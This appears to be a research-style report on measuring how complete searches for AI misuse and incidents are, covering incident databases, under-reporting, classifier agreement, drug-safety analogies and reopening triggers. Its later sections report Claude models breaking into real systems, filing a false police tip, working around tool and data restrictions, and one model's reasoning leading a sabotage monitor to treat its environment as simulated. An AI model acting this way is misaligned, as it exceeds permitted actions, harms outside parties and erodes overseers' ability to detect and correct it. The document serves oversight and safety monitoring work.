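The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or neither. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Because AIM processes news in four-day windows, it may count later coverage of an event as a new incident.

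MIT's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses language models to sort AIID's reports. Because the tracker is not a separate collection, a provider that finds the same categories in both learns nothing about what AIID lacks.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of the events that reached each filter passed it, only 12% of all events would enter the database. A letting agent who spots a fake reference, for example, will probably have no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it, so the case would fail at the second filter.

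Incident reports are most likely to cover sudden, shocking harms to English-speaking consumers, and least likely to cover slow or scattered harms or harms to people whom the press rarely covers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude gradual harm. People also hide some uses, such as unauthorised use of AI at work. Legal duties to report cover few systems, and authorities need not publish the reports they receive. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

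### When reports stop bringing new categories

A discovery curve for incident reports can flatten because people have stopped reporting new kinds of incident. Suppose a category makes up 5% of all incidents, but people report it at one hundredth of the rate of the others. It would then make up about 0.05% of reports, and the chance of seeing it in 300 further reports would be only 15%. If those reports contained no new category, the rule of three would correctly limit the missing categories to about 1% of reports, but it would not limit their share of incidents.

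Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI increases reporting to AIID, while familiarity reduces it because routine failures stop being news. It says under-reporting is probably the larger effect. Companies' own reports depend on how much they invest in detection, since those that invest more find more violations.

Incident reports may miss new threats entirely. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a security community's ranking of risks with public incidents. Experts ranked the poisoning of an AI system's persistent memory fourth of 20 risks, but it came about sixteenth in the incident data, with almost no cases. Lambros and Wilson think the incident data has not caught up with the threat. The experts could also have overestimated it,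 and the lack of reports does not establish which explanation is right.

Incident reports are better at exposing gaps in a search. Suppose incident collections describe 25 kinds of chatbot misuse, and the provider searches its sample again using those descriptions and finds cases of 20 of them. If the original audit found 16 of those 20, its recall for these categories is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. As with historical backtests, recall is probably lower for categories that nobody has reported.

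### How much the collections overlap

Allmendinger and colleagues combined records from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They grouped records with similar text and dates, then had a language model decide which described the same incident. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM alone. At least 68% of the incidents were therefore missing from both AIID and AIAAIC, the two collections that people edit.

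That split does not show how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM, and capture-recapture cannot be used without that number. The formula would give a total of about 15,000 incidents if AIM held half of them and about 27,000 if it held a quarter. Neither figure would be reliable. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says that AIM and AIAAIC index similar public reports. An event that never reached the press is likely to be missing from all three, which makes the estimate too low.

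Merging errors can instead make the estimate too high. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This is sensible for a catalogue, but every missed match between two collections makes their overlap look smaller, which raises the estimated total.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from AIM. They had removed duplicates, so these figures show each source's contribution but not how much the sources overlapped.

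Social media posts are a source of incident reports that does not depend on journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts in which people described AI systems acting deceptively or against instructions. It merged 895 reports by comparing their wording, the product and the type of action, and people checked 14 viral cases individually. According to the paper, this could still leave duplicates or merge separate incidents. A provider could use such posts to look for categories that the press has missed, although people are also more likely to post about dramatic failures.

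### How language models sort incident reports

Several recent studies report good agreement when language models sort incidents, but they mostly test whether a model can apply an existing list of categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for example, compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents. For comparison, the table includes the study by Jiao and colleagues, in which people did the sorting.

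| Study | Task | Agreement | Cases that fit no category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two Claude models assign one of 24 risk types, among other labels | Kappa 0.92 with a person across all labels; 0.88 to 0.90 between models on risk type | "Unknown" if evidence is missing; no option for a new type |
| MIT | Eight models use five classifications, one with the same 24 types | After prompt changes, Opus 4.6 at least matched the agreement between two experts | Models must choose a category |
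| Lambros and Wilson | Three models assign one of 20 security risks | 13% to 93% of labels correct, depending on the risk | "Out of scope" |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A model decides whether incidents match a question | Kappa 0.69 and 0.81 with people; 0.56 and 0.68 between people | "Indeterminate" |
| Jiao and colleagues | People assign types of harm and failure | Alpha 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for failure | 112 cases left without a category of harm to the child |

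Two models can score high on agreement without discovering anything. If they use the same 24 types, both would probably file fake references under fraud and scams, and so agree perfectly. MIT's ten incidents are also too few to cover all 24 types.

Lambros and Wilson show that it matters whether a classifier can reject every category. People had judged about 38% of their 1,200 test incidents to fit none of the listed categories. A classifier that could not answer "out of scope" put all of these in a category, while a large language model that could give that answer recognised 49% of them. The classifier still had the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.86, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for four large models. A provider choosing a model by that score would therefore have picked one that could not identify unfamiliar incidents.

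A provider that uses an "out of scope" answer, or any other residual code, should also separate cases outside its subject from cases within it that match no category. Lambros and Wilson's three models answered "out of scope" for 2,394 of 6,639 incidents. Many of these involved real harms, such as those from biased hiring tools or facial recognition, but the list covers only security risks in language models.

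Jiao and colleagues found new types by reading a first set of incidents before finalising their codebook. They added types for cases such as compulsive use of AI and the sexualisation of children, which did not fit well into lists designed for adults. The 112 incidents without a category were a different problem, because the reports contained too little information to identify the harm to the child.

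Automatic tools for handling duplicates need a similar safeguard. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes linking each new report to related incidents already in AIID, which would save editors work. Any ranking by similarity has a top result, even for a report unlike anything in the database, so editors should read the reports whose best match is weak.

### What drug safety monitoring can teach

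Drug regulators have relied for decades on doctors, pharmacists and others to voluntarily report suspected side effects. *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* describes this reporting as the main way of monitoring new medicines. The World Health Organization set up its international monitoring programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found these systems missed as many as 94% of the adverse drug reactions detected by monitoring in hospitals and general practices. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canada's programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, however, 72% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

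These measurements need a count that does not depend on voluntary reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with side effects per 10,000 doses recorded in a study that actively monitored patients.

An AI provider can estimate a reporting rate the same way from its own traffic. If the example audit finds six fake references in 300,000 conversations, a month of 30 million conversations should contain about 600. If letting agents reported three of them, the reporting rate was about 0.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2% to 1.4%, because the audit found so few cases. The provider can't apply that rate to other categories, because rates can vary widely even for severe skin reactions, as the Canadian and Australian figures show.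 It also can't measure the rate for a category it has never recognised.

Voluntary reports can still reveal new side effects, including ones too rare or slow to appear in a trial. Analysts look for a reaction that is unusually common among the reports for one drug. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports for a drug mention hearing loss, compared with 500 of 100,000 for all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is

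$$\frac{20/980}{500/99{,}500}\approx4.1.$$

Analysts would treat this as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug causes hearing loss. The ratio can be useful even when most cases go unreported, as long as the likelihood of reporting hearing loss, relative to other reactions, is about the same for each drug. A provider could similarly compare complaints about a new voice feature with complaints about its other products, and investigate if impersonation makes up an unusually large share of the voice complaints.

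With that method, analysts can count a problem only if it already has a name. Drug analysts use standard dictionaries of medical terms, and their discoveries are often new links between known drugs and known reactions. With AI misuse, the category itself may be new, so someone has to read the reports that don't fit existing labels well.

Reporting rates for drugs also change for reasons unrelated to harm. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists several, including media attention, changes in the law, whether the reaction is already known, and how new the drug is to the market. The same influences could make reports about a new AI product fall after its launch, even if people were misusing it just as often.

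Drug researchers can compare the number of reports with the number of prescriptions or doses sold, but Mengesha and colleagues note that for most AI harms, nobody outside the company knows how many people use the system. A drug's composition also usually stays the same for years, so reports have time to accumulate. An AI provider may replace a model within months, before anyone has reported a rare kind of misuse that the old model made possible.

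## Deciding to stop, and when to reopen the search

The provider in the invented example audit now has several measures of what its search may have missed. The missing mass is only 0.4% of flagged conversations, but in the planted test the search missed about a third of the types with ten cases. These figures measure different kinds of omission, so their average would be meaningless. The provider can instead report them together, compare them with the harm it is trying to prevent, and say when the result will be out of date.

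### A statement of completeness

Suppose the audit's month was May 2026, and reviewers read 3,000 leftovers and found no misuse. A full statement would have nine parts.

| Part | What to state | The example audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose traffic, and how the provider sampled it | Consumer chatbot; a random 300,000 of about 30 million conversations |
| Period | First and last dates | 1 to 31 May 2026 |
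| Grain | The rule that separates categories, and the resulting count | Separate categories for misuse that needs different safeguards; 37 to 41 categories |
| Detectable prevalence | A prevalence and the chance of finding a category that common | 1 in 5,000, with about an 85% chance (possibly as low as 62%) |
| Category recall | The share of planted types found, by number of cases | 65% with ten cases, 95% with 100 |
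| Missing mass | The share of items in unseen categories, and the estimated total number of categories | 0.4% of flagged conversations, perhaps 0.8%; at least 40 to 49 categories |
| Leftover check | How many leftovers people read, what they found, and the upper limit | 3,000 read, no misuse found; up to about 300 missed conversations |
| Known exclusions | Traffic and content that the search did not cover | Business accounts, other companies' software, attached files |
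| Expiry | The date or event that ends the claim | 31 August 2026, or the next new model or tool |

The missing mass is the easiest figure to misuse as a measure of completeness. An estimated 99.6% of flagged conversations belong to categories the audit has already found, but that share is high because nearly all flagged conversations belong to common categories. The audit found 40 of an estimated 48 or more categories, which is at most 83%, and the estimate leaves out any category the pipeline can't recognise.

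A rare category can also include many conversations. A category at 1 in 5,000 would have 6,000 conversations in the month, and the audit had about a 15% chance of missing it.

Companies already publish claims with limits of this kind. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It limited the claim to harm caused largely by the models' own actions and excluded threats that mainly involve people deliberately misusing the models.

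### Thresholds that depend on harm

Whether 1 in 5,000 is good enough depends on what the missing category might be. Let $L$ be the most harm the provider would tolerate from one category in a month, $h$ the average harm per conversation, and $T$ the number of conversations. The highest tolerable prevalence is then

$$p^*=\frac{L}{hT}.$$

If each conversation does 100 times as much harm, the search has to detect categories that are 100 times rarer. The thresholds below are invented, but the last column uses the audit's planted test.

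| Kind of misuse | Tolerable conversations a month | Tolerable prevalence | Chance that the audit would find a category this common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance, such as junk reviews | 6,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 85% |
| Fraud against individuals | 600 | 1 in 50,000 | 32% |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Fewer than 1 | Below 1 in 30 million | Under 0.1% |

The audit is probably adequate for nuisances. To have the same 85% chance with fraud, the provider would need about 3 million conversations, ten times as many, which would be expensive but possible.

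For the last row, no sample would be enough. Suppose a year's traffic of 360 million conversations contained one catastrophic request. The provider would have to read 342 million conversations to have a 95% chance of reading that one. Even if the provider read them all, its pipeline would probably miss the request if it recognises only 10% of categories that have a single case. If the search did find the request, the user would already have received an answer.

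For these harms, the provider needs safeguards that don't depend on finding a case first. If it can describe the harm, it can run a detector on all traffic. For harms it can't describe, it can limit what the model can do. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, show how such limits can help when a search misses the harm. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe, but that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation would have worked without anyone predicting what Claude would do. It is harder to isolate a product that people use because it can browse the web.

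Nobody knows how harmful an undiscovered category is, so the provider cannot choose a threshold for each one. It can instead set thresholds for broad areas, such as fraud, harassment and weapons, and sample more heavily where the threshold is lowest. The search for a severe harm outside those areas would still be only as sensitive as the general search.

### What another round of searching would find

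For less severe harms, the provider can compare the cost of more searching with what it would probably find. At Clio's estimated fees, processing another 300,000 conversations would cost about $150. Staff time would cost more, because the search should flag about 2,000 of those conversations, and reading them at two minutes each would take 67 hours.

If eight categories are unseen, as Chao1 estimates, the formula from fuzzing predicts about five new categories in the next round, two in the second, and 0.7 in the third. The reading time per new category therefore rises from 13 hours to 36 and then to about 100. Because Chao1 is a lower bound, the later rounds could yield more new categories than predicted.

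The provider would probably gain more by repairing the pipeline than by collecting more data. The audit's 28 larger categories average 71 cases each, and in the planted test the search found 85% of types with 30 cases. If real categories are as easy to find as planted ones, about five more of a similar size are already in the sample but missing from the list. Given the interval for recall, the number could be anywhere from one to 17. Each would account for about 7,000 conversations a month, compared with about 100 for a typical category that another round would find. Collecting more data makes sense once the pipeline recognises most of what it reads in the planted test.

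While a provider waits for a better search, users and victims go unwarned. Anthropic's incomplete first scan for cybersecurity incidents relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on a preliminary analysis. Publishing early was still reasonable, since the affected organisations needed to know. A provider in that position can publish an early statement, mark it as provisional, and list the unsearched data under exclusions.

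### Why the judgement expires

A completeness statement describes past traffic, and traffic can change quickly even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates of known misbehaviour during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these deployments, so users' behaviour does not account for all of the variation.

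A new model can make a rare category much more frequent. Extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. A sample of 300,000 replies would have about a 26% chance of containing a case at the GPT-5 rate and a 99.8% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The GPT-5 rate is uncertain because it is based on very few cases.

Old samples also can't contain uses that began after the provider drew them. Williams and colleagues write that past conversations may stop resembling current ones because of new applications, connections to other companies' tools, world events, changes to privacy settings and seasonal use. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

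When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, it found that some kinds of misuse "were absent or much rarer in text-only interactions", as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. The previous model gave similar results in the same environment. A complete list of misuse in text chats would have left out some of what happened when the model could click and type.

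Users adapt to detection as well. Suppose the provider adds a category for fake reference letters to its codebook and starts refusing requests for them. Some users will then ask for the same letter as a prop in a short story, which the codebook excludes as fiction. The number of recorded cases would fall even if the misuse had not. To check, the provider can read a random sample of the conversations that each exclusion rule removes and see whether the excluded group grew after the refusals began.

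A search can become less sensitive when the model changes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught every incident in the test except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Recall measured on one model's transcripts may therefore overstate recall on the next model's.

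Continued sampling helps but is slow. Suppose that after the audit the provider reads 30,000 random conversations each month. A new category that occurs in 1 in 5,000 conversations will appear in that sample an average of six times a month. With the recall measured earlier, the provider has about a 32% chance of finding the category in the first month and about a 65% chance by the end of the third, if it pools the samples. By then, users will have had about 18,000 conversations in that category.

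### Triggers for reopening

The provider can respond faster if it decides in advance which events will reopen the search. Most of these events call for a limited search instead of a new audit.

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| A new model | Search simulated replies before release and real traffic afterwards |
| A new tool or product | Sample its traffic separately |
| Growth in the residual code | Read the new items and cluster them on their own |
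| An outside report that fits no category | Write a definition and search the old sample for it |
| A failed planted test | Find the stage that lost the cases, repair it and rerun the old sample |
| Data that the search should have covered but didn't | Search that data, then look for other gaps with the same cause |

Two of these triggers need numeric thresholds, or staff will argue about them each time. If the residual code usually receives 20 clear but unfamiliar items a month, 30 is a workable limit, because the count will reach it by chance in only about 2% of months. A smaller rise also matters if several of the items describe the same thing. For planted tests, suppose the search previously found 13 of 20 planted types, with ten cases of each, and now finds six. If recall had not changed, a fall that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

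Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first scan of its own logs. That scan missed an incident that was about seven months old when Anthropic found it in August. An old sample can therefore remain useful for at least that long, although keeping it increases the privacy risk.

Gaps in the data can be hard to notice because they produce no warning. Anthropic gave about 50,000 contractors a version of Claude without its usual filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, one setting turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Anyone who looked only at the log of flags would have seen no problem. A simple precaution is to compare the number of conversations each product handled with the number the filter recorded as checked.

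A reopened search needs its own test of recall. When Anthropic widened its scan to 481 million transcripts, it found all four known incidents again. This suggests the scan worked, but four successes out of four give a 95% interval for recall of 40% to 100%. The incidents were also alike, since Anthropic says all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

### Anthropic's October 2026 review

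On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published more cases, this time from evaluations and its own staff's use of Claude. They include the two kinds of action described earlier, submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data, and two others. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the other, it got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers all of these much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

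The best publicly documented case took place on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

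The notification came 81 days after the action. That delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the case and then report it, so detection alone may have been faster. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so nobody outside Anthropic had noticed anything to report. Public incident reports would therefore not have shortened the delay.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes an earlier search in which Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors looked for models escaping their test environments and for faults in how staff had set those environments up. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems among the evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling. That search did not cover cases like the false tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been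 released and visiting public web pages was part of its task. The August result, even if correct, is therefore not evidence that such cases are absent.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its October list is complete, and it describes the impact as minimal for the cases "identified to date". It attributes most of the behaviours to a single tendency it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A codebook organised by action would therefore gain several categories from the October cases, while one organised by cause might gain only one, or none if it already included persistence.

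In its September findings, Anthropic concluded that the cybersecurity incidents were more severe examples of known kinds of misalignment, not a new kind. A search that reports only new categories would have left them out, even though they changed the company's view of how much harm those kinds could do. A provider should therefore reopen its assessment of a known category when a case is much worse than any before it.

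### What the law requires

Current rules require some companies to look for serious risks and report serious incidents, but none of the three main texts sets a standard for how complete a search must be, such as a minimum recall, detectable prevalence or sample size.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Companies sign it voluntarily, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying other risks on a similar scale, using evidence that includes past incidents and monitoring after release. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code doesn't state how likely this testing must be to find such behaviour if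 it exists, so a fairly weak search could satisfy the requirement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

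All three set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens, so a company that searches less will have less to report. Because the rules concern large-scale harm, a provider could probably comply with all of them without looking for fake references.
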